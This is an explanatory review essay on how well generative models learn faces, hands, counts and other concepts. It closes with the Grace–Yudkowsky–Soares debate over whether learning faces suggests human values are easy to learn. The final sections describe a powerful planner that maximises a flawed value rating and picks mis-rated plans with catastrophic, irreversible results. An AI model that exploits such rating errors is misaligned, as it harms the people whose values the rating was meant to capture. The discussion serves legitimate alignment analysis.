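Two models trained on the same data may agree because both have learned its quirks. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that this makes agreement between models trained on different data more convincing. But *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that large models' training data often overlaps because developers take much of it from the internet.

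*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) concludes that nobody can yet fully separate the effects of shared data from those of shared structure in the world. Part of the difficulty is conceptual, because two large, representative samples have similar statistics when they come from the same world. Models trained on them would therefore agree under either explanation.

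Models can also agree because they share a design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, so some of the similarity exists before any learning. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four language models and found that, by one measure, the type of design predicted agreement better than the data source or the organisation that trained the model. Four models are too few to settle the question, and models with similar designs tend to have similar training data.

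Artificial data allow a cleaner test. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trained models on separate sets of tasks from a synthetic world. The models developed similar representations, which partly supports the argument that fewer representations are possible when a model must solve many tasks. However, later training on certain tasks caused models to store new entities outside the shared arrangement, so models with similar representations may still learn new things differently.

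Even complete agreement between representations would not establish everything the hypothesis claims. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and suggests a more modest reading in which models share a statistical model of whatever produces their observations.

The same objection about data applies to the face experiments. Splitting CelebA in two removes shared photographs, but both halves still contain photographs of celebrities, cropped and aligned by the same software. Asperti and Tonelli's generators were all trained on CelebA or a subset of it. A stronger test would be to train generators on independently gathered photographs of different populations, prepared in different ways.

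Comparisons with brains avoid part of this problem, because neither monkeys nor people learned faces from CelebA. A shared training set is therefore less likely to explain why single units in a β-VAE match single macaque neurons, although the model did train on mirror images of the photographs shown to the monkeys.

### Which faces look alike to people?

Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, compared six networks with the judgements of 864 people. All six had the same basic convolutional design but learned different tasks:

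- Two learned to identify people, one from photographs and one from computer-rendered faces.
- Two were VAEs, again one for photographs and one for rendered faces.
- One learned inverse rendering, which means working out the shape, skin texture, expression, head angle and lighting that software had used to render a face.
- One learned to name the objects in ImageNet photographs.

Each participant saw six pairs of faces at a time and arranged the pairs by how different the two faces in each looked. A network's prediction for a pair was the distance between its internal responses to the two faces. The researchers compared the network's ordering of the six pairs with the participant's, using a correlation that is 1 when the orders match and averages 0 when they are unrelated.

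No network did significantly better than any other on randomly chosen, front-facing rendered faces. Guo and colleagues suggest two reasons. Flexible networks may give similar answers for pictures like those they trained on, whatever their task. Two faces with very different shapes also usually differ in colour and surface texture, so a model that compares colours can rank pairs of faces in much the same order as one that compares shapes.

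To separate the networks, the researchers adjusted the faces step by step until the networks disagreed about them. They trained several copies of each network from different random starting points. For each network, they measured how well a second copy predicted its ordering, and how well the best rival did. If $r_{\text{copy}}$ and $r_{\text{rival}}$ are these two correlations, the procedure tries to raise

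$$u = -e^{-10\,(r_{\text{copy}}-r_{\text{rival}})}$$

averaged over all the networks and their layers. If both correlations are 0.9, $u$ is −1. If the rival's falls to 0.6, $u$ rises to −0.05, and there is little left to gain. If the rival does better than the copy by 0.1, $u$ drops to −2.7. The formula therefore concentrates on cases in which one network could be mistaken for another. Further constraints kept the pictures looking like faces.

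| Test faces | Random pairs | Pairs designed to divide the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered, facing forward | No significant differences | The identification network and VAE trained on rendered faces did worse than the other four |
| Rendered, heads turned | Inverse rendering, identification from rendered faces and the photograph VAE did best | Inverse rendering and the photograph VAE did best |
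| Generated by StyleGAN3 | Identification from photographs did best | Identification from photographs and object naming did best |

Across all six conditions, inverse rendering, identification from photographs and object naming did best, with no significant difference between them. Guo and colleagues think this is because all three tasks reward a network for ignoring changes in angle and lighting that don't alter who or what is in the picture. The inverse rendering network did especially well on the kind of rendered faces it had trained on, so the evidence for that task is less general than it looks. The study also tested only one network design and one version of each task.

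The two VAEs were the only generative models in the study, and neither was among the best performers overall. To rebuild a photograph, a VAE has to record lighting and other details that people may disregard when judging whether two faces are alike. So learning to reproduce faces does not guarantee that a model's measure of similarity will match people's, though GANs and diffusion models might do better. None of the six networks predicted people's judgements as well as other people's judgements did.

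The designed pairs show that models can agree on typical faces and still differ. Similarly, a comparison that uses only a small set of pictures can miss differences between vision and language models.

### Seeing faces in objects

Models can also be compared with people on pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in objects. In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) collected 5,000 web images of such objects and marked each face by hand. They then tested two versions of RetinaFace, a leading detector of human faces. The scores below are average precision, which combines how many of the marked faces a detector finds with how often its detections are correct. A perfect detector would score 100 percent.

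| Further training | MobileNet version | ResNet-50 version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Faces in objects | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal faces and faces in objects | 36.4% | 31.7% |

The original detectors missed most of the faces in objects, and more training on human faces barely helped. Training on animal faces helped much more. Hamilton and colleagues say it closes about half the gap between training on human faces and training on faces in objects. This is true for the ResNet-50 version, but for the MobileNet version it closes only 29 percent of the gap.

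Animal faces vary far more than human ones in colour, structure and proportions. A detector that has to recognise both a frog and a horse can't depend on human skin or a human nose, and has to accept a looser arrangement of parts. In line with this, a network trained on both animals and objects represented animal and object faces similarly, and human faces differently. Training on faces in objects also made the detectors better at finding animal faces. Adding blur, noise and other distortions to the training pictures helped only slightly or not at all.

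A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that many of the test images may just look more like animals, since annotators saw animals in the objects about as often as they saw humans. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that human pareidolia may come partly from an evolved need to spot animals. Their experiment makes this plausible but cannot test how pareidolia evolved.

The low scores do not necessarily mean that the detectors learned a different idea of what a face looks like. They were originally trained to find human faces, and detecting anything else counted as a mistake. A person, by contrast, can see a face in a plug socket while knowing that it isn't one.

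Hamilton and colleagues also used a simple model to explain why people don't see faces everywhere. Suppose a face needs two eyes, a nose and a mouth, each in its own region, with no other features in the way. If each of the four features appears at random an average of $\lambda$ times per region, the probability of a face is

$$P = \lambda^4 e^{-16\lambda}$$

This is highest at $\lambda = 1/4$, when each region contains an average of one feature of any kind, because plain images rarely have all the parts and busy ones have too many in the wrong places. In an experiment with images of random noise, people reported the most faces at an intermediate level of detail, and so did the retrained detectors. But the model predicts a peak for almost any arrangement of parts, so the similar results are only weak evidence that people and detectors use the same features.

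Villani and Maiello (2026) made a more specific comparison in *The strength of face pareidolia varies across images*, using seven observers and 75 of the images with faces. Images that an earlier rater had marked as harder were also harder for the observers, and two detectors trained on faces in objects were less confident about them. The observers' ratings of how face-like each image looked correlated with one another at 0.70 on average. But the detectors had learned from examples that people had marked, so these results do not show that they would have come to detect the same faces on their own.

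## Which familiar things have generative models learned badly?

Image generators that drew convincing faces in 2022 and 2023 often drew hands with six fingers. A few years earlier, GANs trained on pictures of churches and bedrooms left out many of the people. Models have also had trouble with written words, spatial relations and numbers of objects. Hands and people are as natural to us as faces are, so these failures are evidence against the idea that whatever is natural to people is easy for models. The rival explanation, that models learn whatever is common in their training data, accounts for some of the failures but not for the hands or the missing people.

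### Hands

*HandRefiner* (2023) shows malformed hands from three leading generators of the time: Stable Diffusion, its successor SDXL, and Midjourney. It is hard to say what share of hands came out wrong, because researchers mostly counted flaws instead. For *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models* (2024), annotators marked 67,685 local flaws in 33,374 images from four generators, about two per image. Hands were the most common place for flaws in all four. *ArtifactLens* (2026) gives the share of images with each kind of flaw in several collections, three of which allow a comparison with faces or heads:

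| Collection | Flawed hands | Flawed faces or heads |
|---|---|---|
| SynArtifact | 38.6% | 29.5% |
| AbHuman | 63.0% | 7.7% |
| MagicBench | 31.8% | 5.9% |

The percentages depend on how each team chose its images, but hands did worse than faces every time.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why generative models draw hands badly. According to *Annotated Hands for Generative Models* (2024), a hand has 15 joints that can each bend to many angles, its fingers look alike, and it may fill only a small part of a photograph. *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* (2025) adds that hands often hold objects that hide some of the fingers. When a hand is small, changes to it also affect few pixels, so its concept signal is weak.

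Training on clear close-ups removes some of these difficulties, but models still make mistakes. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) trained a diffusion model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background, and the model still drew hands with extra or missing fingers. So neither small size nor hidden fingers can fully explain the mistakes.

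*Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a diffusion model generates hands with the wrong number of fingers. The model had learned faces from CelebA-HQ and was then trained further on 5,050 photographs of hands, all showing exactly five fingers. With the slowest and most accurate generation method, 10.8 percent of the hands had the wrong number of fingers and another 2.4 percent had other serious flaws. With one faster method, increasing the number of denoising steps from 25 to 100 cut the other flaws from 18.1 to 10.6 percent, but wrong finger counts rose from 13.0 to 14.6 percent.

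The error rate was lower for simpler things. Models trained on pictures with at most one mug, one apple and one clock exceeded that limit in 5.0 percent of cases, and models trained on plain geometric shapes did so in 0.6 percent. Fu and colleagues attribute the differences to the complexity of the shapes. But the simpler collections had 30,000 images each, about six times as many as the hand collection, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

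Kamb and Ganguli attribute three-legged trousers to distant parts of a picture forming separately late in generation. This explanation probably applies to hands too. Every finger can look right while the number of fingers is wrong. Fingers also lack the fixed positions that eyes have in aligned photographs of faces, because hands open, close and turn.

Several remedies give the model information about the structure of a hand. *HandRefiner* fits a three-dimensional hand model, which always has five fingers, to the malformed hand, then uses a diffusion model to redraw only that area. *Annotated Hands* adds three channels of annotation to each training picture. Fu and colleagues trained their model to generate an outline mask of the hand along with the photograph. This reduced wrong finger counts at every setting they compared, in one case from 16.0 to 9.7 percent, although the Fréchet inception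 distance got worse.

Developers now also check for these flaws directly. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) describes training a model to prefer pictures without anatomical errors. The scoring checklist in *Mage-Flow* (2026) includes items for hands with exactly five separate fingers and for matching eyes.

Hands and bodies were still a weak point in an August 2026 study, *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*. Hu, Zhao and colleagues gave deliberately complicated requests to Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX, and analysed 23 people's judgements of 600 of the resulting images. About half the images showed people or hands. Most viewers found no defect in 18 of these, compared with 136 of the images of objects and scenes. Viewers may notice flaws in bodies more readily than in objects or scenes, which would exaggerate the difference.

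The best current models may draw hands better. In expert ratings reported in *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 9.1 out of 10 overall, while recent versions of Imagen and FLUX scored between 4.3 and 4.7. These ratings cover pictures of all kinds, so they don't show how much the drawing of hands has improved.

### People missing from churches and bedrooms

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for things that GANs leave out. They used a network to assign each pixel in 10,000 real photographs and 10,000 generated pictures to one of 336 classes, such as "bed" or "person", then compared how much area each class covered in the two sets. They summarised the differences with a version of the Fréchet inception distance based on these areas. For bedrooms, this distance was 428 for an early GAN, 85 for Progressive GAN and 23 for StyleGAN,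 compared with about 6 for two samples of real photographs. Although StyleGAN had the lowest distance of the three, it still drew too few people.

The people might have been in the pictures but too distorted for the network to recognise. To find out, the team took real photographs of people in these places and looked for the closest picture the GAN could make. Searching for the right latent code didn't work, because the generator had 15 layers. They instead searched for a set of activations $r$ partway through the generator, from which the remaining layers $G_f$ could rebuild the photograph $x$:

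$$r^* = \arg\min_r \; \ell\big(G_f(r),\,x\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how different two pictures look. The later layers can produce everything the whole generator can, so if they cannot draw something, neither can the whole generator. The method rebuilt the GAN's own pictures almost perfectly. It is less conclusive for real photographs, because the search stayed close to activations that the early layers normally produce and could have missed an unusual way of drawing a person.

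In the rebuilt photographs, the church or bedroom remained but large human figures disappeared. There were no blurred or deformed people in their place.

The way GANs are trained may explain this. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) describes two proposed causes. One is that a discriminator of limited size cannot in general detect that a kind of picture is missing. The other is that GAN training can behave like minimising the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

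$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,p)=\int q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx$$

where $q$ is the generator's distribution and $p$ is the distribution of real photographs. Suppose 2 percent of church photographs include people, and a generator omits all of these but is otherwise perfect. The divergence is then $\log(1/0.98)$, or about 0.02, so the omission costs almost nothing. With $p$ and $q$ swapped, it would be infinite. The swapped version is the one that a diffusion model's denoising error limits, so diffusion training should penalise omissions much more heavily.

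A badly drawn person also gives the discriminator an easy clue that a picture is fake, whereas a church with nobody outside looks normal. A generator trained on portraits can't avoid the difficulty by leaving people out, because every photograph contains a face. Progressive GAN drew convincing celebrities when trained on CelebA-HQ but left people out when trained on pictures of churches, so its success with portraits depended partly on a collection that contained nothing else. The church experiment measured whole figures, not faces, but any person the model leaves out is also a missing face.

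Frequency does not explain the omission. Bau and colleagues point out that people are more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the GAN omitted people rather than fountains.

### Six dots become four to nine

Generative models also miscount in pictures much simpler than those of hands. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, trained GANs and VAEs on pictures that all had the same number of coloured dots. A GAN trained on pictures with six dots drew anywhere from four to nine. The counts centred on the right number, with a slight tendency to be too high, and varied more when the training pictures had more dots. Monkeys make a similar pattern of errors when judging numbers of dots.

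Lack of data cannot explain these mistakes, because the training sets had at least 100,000 pictures, each with the right number of dots. The models treated the number as something that could vary a little, like a colour or a position. In another test, all the training pictures showed circles that were either 30 or 40 percent red, but the model most often drew circles about 35 percent red. Such blending is useful for inventing a new face shape, but it produces errors when only certain values are allowed. The same blending, called mode interpolation, explains the extra fingers in the 2024 hand experiment.

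The team also tested how many combinations of features a training set needs before a model generates new ones. They used circles that varied in size, horizontal and vertical position, and share of red, for about 2,000 possible combinations. Models trained on 10 to 20 combinations reproduced those almost exactly, while models trained on around 100 also produced many new ones. Halving or doubling the number of pictures made no difference, nor did making the network eight times larger, so the result depended on the variety of combinations.

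This helps explain why generators can produce unfamiliar mixtures of familiar facial features. But the models could not distinguish allowed new combinations from disallowed ones. Zhao and colleagues note that a model trained on white swans and black birds of other species might wrongly generate a black swan.

### Numbers, words and positions in 2026

Recent generators do much better on simple requests. GenEval, a widely used test, asks for up to four objects of one kind, or for one object in a given position relative to another. The SDXL scores below come from *DraCo* (2025) and the others from *Nucleus-Image* (2026):

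| Model | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 39% | 15% |
| Qwen-Image | 89% | 76% |
| Nucleus-Image | 78% | 85% |

GenEval's automatic marking is now too unreliable to separate the best systems. For *EPIC* (2026), researchers had another AI model check 227 pictures that GenEval had marked wrong, and it judged 84 percent of them correct. *Everything in Its Place* (2026), a harder test of 23 models, reports that they drew the requested objects well but were less accurate on relative position, on which object hides another, and on cause and effect.

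Models have improved even more at rendering written text. On LongText-Bench, a test of rendering longer passages, *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) reports a score of under 2 percent for Janus-Pro-7B, a small open model, and 96 percent for GPT Image 2. On a test with two to five separate pieces of text per picture, GPT Image 2 got about 90 percent of the words right, however many pieces there were. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports a slight decline for its own model, from 89 percent with two pieces to 86 percent with five. Models can also score well despite visual flaws. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) points out that LongText-Bench mainly checks whether software can read the characters, and that its passages are under 100 characters long.

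Generative models still often draw the wrong number of objects when a request calls for many. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, tested five open models and had people count the objects in 3,088 images. They changed the number in a request while keeping the starting noise the same. For requests of two to eight objects, when the number drawn changed, the larger request produced more objects 80 to 99 percent of the time. For requests of 12 to 30, the models drew the right number in at most 21 percent of images.

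Some models followed large numbers roughly, but others hardly responded to them. Qwen-Image drew more objects as the requested number rose, up to 25. Changing "twelve" to "twenty-five" in a prompt for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium kept the layout and changed the count in no consistent direction. But when generation started from a noisy picture of the right number of objects in a grid, the same model drew the correct number in 59 percent of images, compared with 4 percent from the words alone. The model could draw that many separate objects, but it failed to arrange them all without the grid.

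Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, suggest one way that placement could go wrong. Suppose a picture has room for $M$ separate objects and the model places $n$ of them at random. Two objects that land in the same place merge, so the average number lost is roughly

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2M}$$

The formula predicts that an image with room for 100 objects will be short by about 0.4 objects on average when 10 are requested, and by about 4 when 30 are requested. The paper's tests of nine systems were consistent with this. Scores fell steeply as the requested number rose, and asking for a grid worked better than asking for a scene or a random arrangement. But the formula can't explain why models sometimes draw too many objects. Some of the images from commercial systems also date from early 2025.

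### Does frequency explain the difference?

Faces are common on the internet, so models might learn them easily just because the training data contains so many. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, tested this idea for 4,029 concepts, from common objects to species of bird. They counted the training examples in which each concept appeared in both the picture and its caption, then compared these counts with the performance of 24 image generators and 10 CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions.

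CLIP's accuracy on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of the concept's frequency, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples improved accuracy about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. The pattern held after researchers removed the 50 million training examples most similar to the test pictures, and also for models trained entirely on synthetic images. On 290 of the rarest concepts, CLIP models were up to 20 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet, though the gap had begun to narrow in larger models.

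The evidence is weaker for image generators. Automatic scores rose with frequency, but less clearly, and human ratings from an earlier study were inconsistent. The team therefore had Stable Diffusion generate portraits of 360 public figures, and six people compared them with real photographs. Likeness improved with the logarithm of how often a person's name appeared in the training captions. So a model can draw convincing faces but still be unable to draw a particular person's.

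Later work found that the frequency of combinations matters too. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how much more often two words appear together in captions than chance would predict, the same quantity Huh and colleagues used in their proof. CLIP was 14 points less accurate at recognising an object in the most unusual pairings than in the most common ones. Pasting a small picture of an unrelated object into a photograph reduced accuracy by up to 10 points. Larger models barely narrowed the gap, from 14.8 points to 13.4. This experiment tested recognition. Generators may depend less on pairings, since the generator that made the test images drew unusual pairs realistically.

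If the trend for public figures also holds for groups, generated faces should be worse for demographic groups that are rare in the training photographs. This is plausible for models trained on FFHQ, which inherits Flickr's biases. But the portrait study compared people by how often their names appeared, not by age, sex or ethnicity. Likeness to one person is also different from general image quality. A GAN might also leave out a rare group instead of generating its faces badly, so a fair test would have to compare how often each group appears as well as the quality of its faces.

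### Rarity, geometry and scale

Rarity in the training pictures best explains failures with things like obscure birds, little-known people and objects that seldom appear together. It can't explain why a model trained only on five-fingered hands draws six fingers, or why GANs turn six dots into nine.

Geometry explains the errors in hands and large crowds better than frequency does, because the parts have to be consistent across the whole picture and have no fixed positions. Masks and grids supply some of that missing structure, and both reduced the errors. Neither frequency nor geometry fully explains why people are missing from GAN scenes, since GAN training also penalizes omissions only lightly.

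The best models have largely stopped making mistakes with short passages of text, simple positions and counts up to four. Scale probably helped, but developers also trained for these skills directly. For example, *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes rewarding a generator for pictures that another model rated correct on counting, spatial relations and text.

A model's failure to draw exactly 25 desks is only weak evidence against natural concepts being easy for models, because people can't see at a glance that there are 25 desks either. Hands are a better counterexample, since anyone can spot a sixth finger. But Fu and colleagues used 5,050 photographs, which is near the low end of the range that diffusion models needed to invent new faces. A much larger collection of hands might have given a lower error rate.

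## Does the ease of learning faces suggest that human values are easy to learn?

Generated faces are good evidence against the old worry that a machine learning human values would drop something essential without anyone noticing. They are much weaker evidence that a learned standard would remain accurate if a powerful system searched for whatever scores highest on it. They also do not show whether a system that understands human values would act on them.

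### Smiles, boredom and noses

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained his pessimism in two essays. "Magical Categories" (2008) argues against the idea that people can give a machine a goal by training it on examples of a simple word such as "happiness". It responds to Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had suggested that machines could learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and then work to increase it. Yudkowsky replied that photographs of smiling people do not determine what a far more powerful system would later count as a smile. Such a system might fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces, which would match the examples but have no value to anyone.

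Yudkowsky's "Value is Fragile" (2009) instead gives examples of how leaving a single thing out of a description of human values could be disastrous, as Grace (2022) summarises it in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. For example, a system that pursued everything people want except avoiding boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever.

Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replied that this shows only what happens when a whole component goes to zero. One could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but models trained on photographs don't make that kind of mistake. She printed eight faces from This Person Does Not Exist, a website that shows StyleGAN portraits, without picking out good ones, and all had noses. She admitted she had once seen a face made of neon green goo. She wrote that people leave out boredom when they try to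 write down human values from memory, much as children leave out the nose when they draw a face from memory. She guessed that in 2009 the plan had seemed closer to writing values down, and that people had kept the conclusion after the method changed.

The nose example is part of Grace's longer argument about $d$, the gap between human values and the values a system ends up with after training. People's values differ, and one person might reach different conclusions after reflecting on different occasions, so a range of values is acceptable and $d$ need not be zero. If people also learn their values from examples, the differences among people's values come from a process like machine learning, and developers could make $d$ smaller by using more data. Grace also found it hard to describe a slight error that would be catastrophic, and asked whether it would be a disaster if a system valued satisfaction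 slightly too much relative to joy.

Her claim about noses holds for portraits, but generative models do leave some things out, such as people in GAN-generated images of churches and bedrooms. Almost every portrait shows a nose, so the analogy works best for values that show in nearly everything people do. A learner could leave out a concern that matters only in rare situations, as the GANs left out people, without its typical output looking wrong.

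Diffusion models drew six-fingered hands, an error closer to the small one Grace has in mind than to a missing nose. Whether such errors matter depends on what people use the model for. A sixth finger spoils one picture, which someone can throw away.

How small $d$ is for faces also depends on who is looking. After brief training, viewers in Gray and colleagues' study caught about half of the StyleGAN3 fakes. Grace judged the faces by whether they looked right to her, and they did.

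### What is the most face-like image?

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, dismissed the analogy on Twitter, asking someone to wake him when the "maximally-facelike image" looks human. He later said he accepted that AIs can work out what a face is, but objected that if someone asks for the most face-like thing possible, the result doesn't look very human.

"The most face-like picture" could mean at least two things: the picture to which a generator assigns the highest probability, or the picture that produces the strongest response in a face-detection network. Grace's defenders pointed out that a face generator does not search for either. It samples pictures roughly in proportion to their probability under the learned distribution, and no amount of extra computing turns that sampling into a search.

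A typical sample can be very far from the most probable point. StyleGAN starts from 512 random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The density of such a list $z$ is proportional to

$$e^{-\lVert z\rVert^2/2}$$

so the most probable single point, called the mode, is the one where all 512 numbers are zero. But the average squared distance from zero is 512, one for each number, which puts a typical sample about $\sqrt{512}$, or 22.6, from the mode. The density there is lower than at the mode by a factor of about $10^{111}$.

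Samples still land there because that region contains nearly all the volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 512 dimensions divides its volume by $2^{512}$, or about $10^{154}$, and the higher density near the centre can't make up for that loss. The chance that a random list falls within 11.3 of zero is below one in $10^{70}$.

A loaded coin shows the same effect without geometry. If heads comes up 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. Any particular sequence with 600 heads is less probable by a factor of about $10^{70}$, but there are so many such sequences that a real run almost always has close to 600 heads. Someone who understood the coin perfectly would be very surprised to see all heads, even though they would name it as the most probable sequence.

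One participant in the 2022 discussion tested the mode, or most probable input, of a face generator by feeding 512 zeros into StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version of StyleGAN. It produced an ordinary human face. This is a fair answer to anyone who expected a monstrous one, but the test is weaker than it seems. StyleGAN rescales its random inputs to a standard length before using them, so an input's distance from zero doesn't affect the picture. The list of zeros is the only input that can't be rescaled, and the network turns it into a separate style code.

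More generally, the most probable input need not produce the most probable picture. A generator can squeeze a large region of inputs into a small set of nearly identical pictures and stretch another region over a wide variety. A picture's density depends on this squeezing and stretching as well as on the density of the input, so finding the most probable picture requires searching among pictures.

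### Blurs and cartoons

In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) carried out this kind of search with diffusion models, including one trained on FFHQ faces at 256 by 256 pixels. They started with a common type of sampler, which follows the score and adds a little fresh noise at every step. At a chosen noise level, they stopped adding noise and followed only the score. If the data followed a bell-shaped distribution, this would lead to the most probable clean picture given the noisy one. Real photographs aren't distributed this way, so the method isn't guaranteed to find the most probable picture.

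The method did produce pictures far more probable than ordinary samples. The team tested it on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures at several noise levels, comparing its result for each one with 512 ordinary completions of the same noisy picture. None of the ordinary completions was more probable than the method's result.

The appearance of these pictures depended on when the researchers stopped adding noise:

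| Noise level at the switch | Resulting picture |
|---|---|
| High | blank |
| Moderate | like a cartoon drawing |
| Low | blurred |

The training collections contained no cartoons. Models trained on churches and on ImageNet also gave unnatural pictures a higher probability than realistic ones.

In a second experiment, Karczewski and colleagues took 192 FFHQ photographs that the model had not trained on and blurred each one at six strengths. Blurring always raised the probability the model assigned to a photograph, and stronger blur raised it more. They also compressed all 1,344 blurred and unblurred pictures into PNG files, a format that loses no detail. File size, a rough measure of how much information a picture contains, had a 97 percent correlation with how improbable the model rated the picture. Very heavily blurred pictures probably account for much of that correlation, so it could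 be lower among ordinary photographs.

Information theory explains the connection. The best possible code for a set of pictures gives a picture of probability $p$ a description of about

$$-\log_2 p \;\text{ bits,}$$

so every bit saved corresponds to a doubling of the probability. A sharp photograph of hair takes many bits because the strands could have fallen in countless other ways, all about equally likely, and each arrangement gets a tiny share of the total. A blurred patch of hair has few alternatives. Sharp photographs as a group are still overwhelmingly more probable, which is why a sampler returns them.

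The simplest model of faces behaves the same way. If face photographs followed a bell-shaped distribution, the most probable one would be the average face, a blur that looks like nobody in particular. One critic of Grace's analogy noted that language models behave similarly. Their most probable essay is a single word or, after correcting for length, the same word over and over.

Soares was therefore right that the extreme looks wrong, at least if the extreme means the most probable image. But the blurs and blank pictures are poor evidence that the models misunderstood faces. Even in a perfect model of a loaded coin, the most probable sequence of flips is unrepresentative, because every flip lands on the favoured side. Some of the excess probability given to blank pictures may be a real error, since a blank picture is not a face, but nobody can say how much because nobody knows the true density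 of face photographs.

Other researchers had attributed the quality of the best diffusion samples to avoiding improbable pictures. Karczewski and colleagues say their results suggest that a good sampler also has to avoid the most probable ones.

### Images that maximise a detector

Most of Grace's critics had the other meaning in mind. They imagined taking a network that judges whether a picture shows a face, such as a GAN's discriminator, and adjusting the pixels to maximize its output. Several predicted grotesque pictures like those from DeepDream, an early program that exaggerated whatever patterns a network detected. None of the critics reported trying this on a face generator's discriminator.

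A discriminator is an odd measure of how realistic a face is. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that at the ideal end of training it outputs one half for every real or generated image, so its output can't be used to rate them. The result also doesn't constrain its output for any other image, and a search for the image with the highest score would probably end at one of those. The generator's images stay realistic because the discriminator keeps learning alongside it. If someone froze the discriminator and kept training the generator, the generator would probably start to produce unrealistic images that the discriminator mistakenly scores highly.

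Searches on other detectors have had mixed results. The optimal stimulus of the 2012 face unit was recognisably a face, while some of Khosla and Wehbe's models of the brain's face area responded most to plain concentric circles. Researchers can also usually find adversarial examples, pictures that a network classifies differently from people. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that these often result from features that help predict the right label in photographs but that people don't notice or use. So a detector can learn its training examples correctly and still respond most strongly to something no person would choose.

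Brain cells can fail in the same way. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, searched for the images that most excite face neurons in macaques. A neural network generated pictures, the team recorded how strongly a neuron fired at each one, and an algorithm used the responses to produce new pictures that would excite the neuron more. The network could draw many things besides realistic objects, so the search wasn't limited to faces.

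The evolved images excited face neurons as much as photographs of faces did. One neuron fired 26 times a second above its background rate for human faces and 18 times for monkey faces. It fired slightly below its background rate for other objects, and 64 times a second for the images evolved to suit it.

The team then showed people 39 images evolved for face neurons and 47 evolved for neurons that preferred other objects. When people described each image in one word, only about 4 percent of the descriptions of the first group were "face", compared with 2 percent for the second. The most common word for the first group was "monkey", at 14 percent. To check whether the images looked unlike faces only because the generator couldn't produce realistic pictures, the researchers also had it redraw photographs of faces. People described these as "face" 30 percent of the time, "man" 20 percent and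 "woman" 13 percent.

For ordinary photographs, face neurons tended to fire more strongly at pictures that people rated as more face-like, even among pictures of objects other than faces. But the evolved images got low ratings from people and some of the strongest responses from the neurons. Someone who tested these neurons only on photographs would have concluded that they track how face-like a picture is.

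One reason may be that the neurons respond to features that faces merely tend to have. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, researchers modelled each recording site's responses using only pictures with no real or illusory face in them. The model still captured the sites' preference for objects that look like faces. Dark holes and round shapes are more common in such objects, so a search that rewards those features won't necessarily settle on a face.

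The monkey experiment supports Soares's point better than the most probable images do, but a single neuron is only a small part of how a monkey recognises faces, and an image that fools one neuron may not fool thousands of them together. Also, people judged the images, while the neurons were from monkeys, which may help explain why "monkey" was the most common description. A fairer test would be to search for a picture that a whole monkey, or a person, takes for a perfect face. Nobody in the exchange knew what that picture would look like, though one commenter suspected that caricatures and cartoons are already a step towards it.

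### Producing the typical and choosing the best

Even if a network could maximise its concept of a face and still produce a human face, the analogy with values would be incomplete. A face generator turns noise into typical faces, but a machine that plans has to rate possible futures and pick good ones. Picking by rating favours futures that are mistakenly rated too highly, a problem that sampling typical faces doesn't have.

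A rating might be right about every plan except one in a million, which it wrongly places above all the others. Someone who draws plans at random will hit one of these mistakes about once in a million tries, but someone who rates ten million plans and picks the highest-rated one will almost certainly choose a mistake, since the list will contain about ten of them. The rating's average accuracy is the same in both cases. The harder a system searches, the more its choice depends on the rare plans where the rating is worst.

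Critics added that mistakes with faces do little harm. Grace's face of green goo hurt no one, and the developers could have used it to improve the model. They might never get that chance with a system that caused a catastrophe with a single mistake. Critics also argued that good average performance is weak evidence about the worst case. One critic guessed that one or two in a million of the website's portraits would look badly wrong, which would be an excellent error rate for portraits but a poor one for irreversible decisions.

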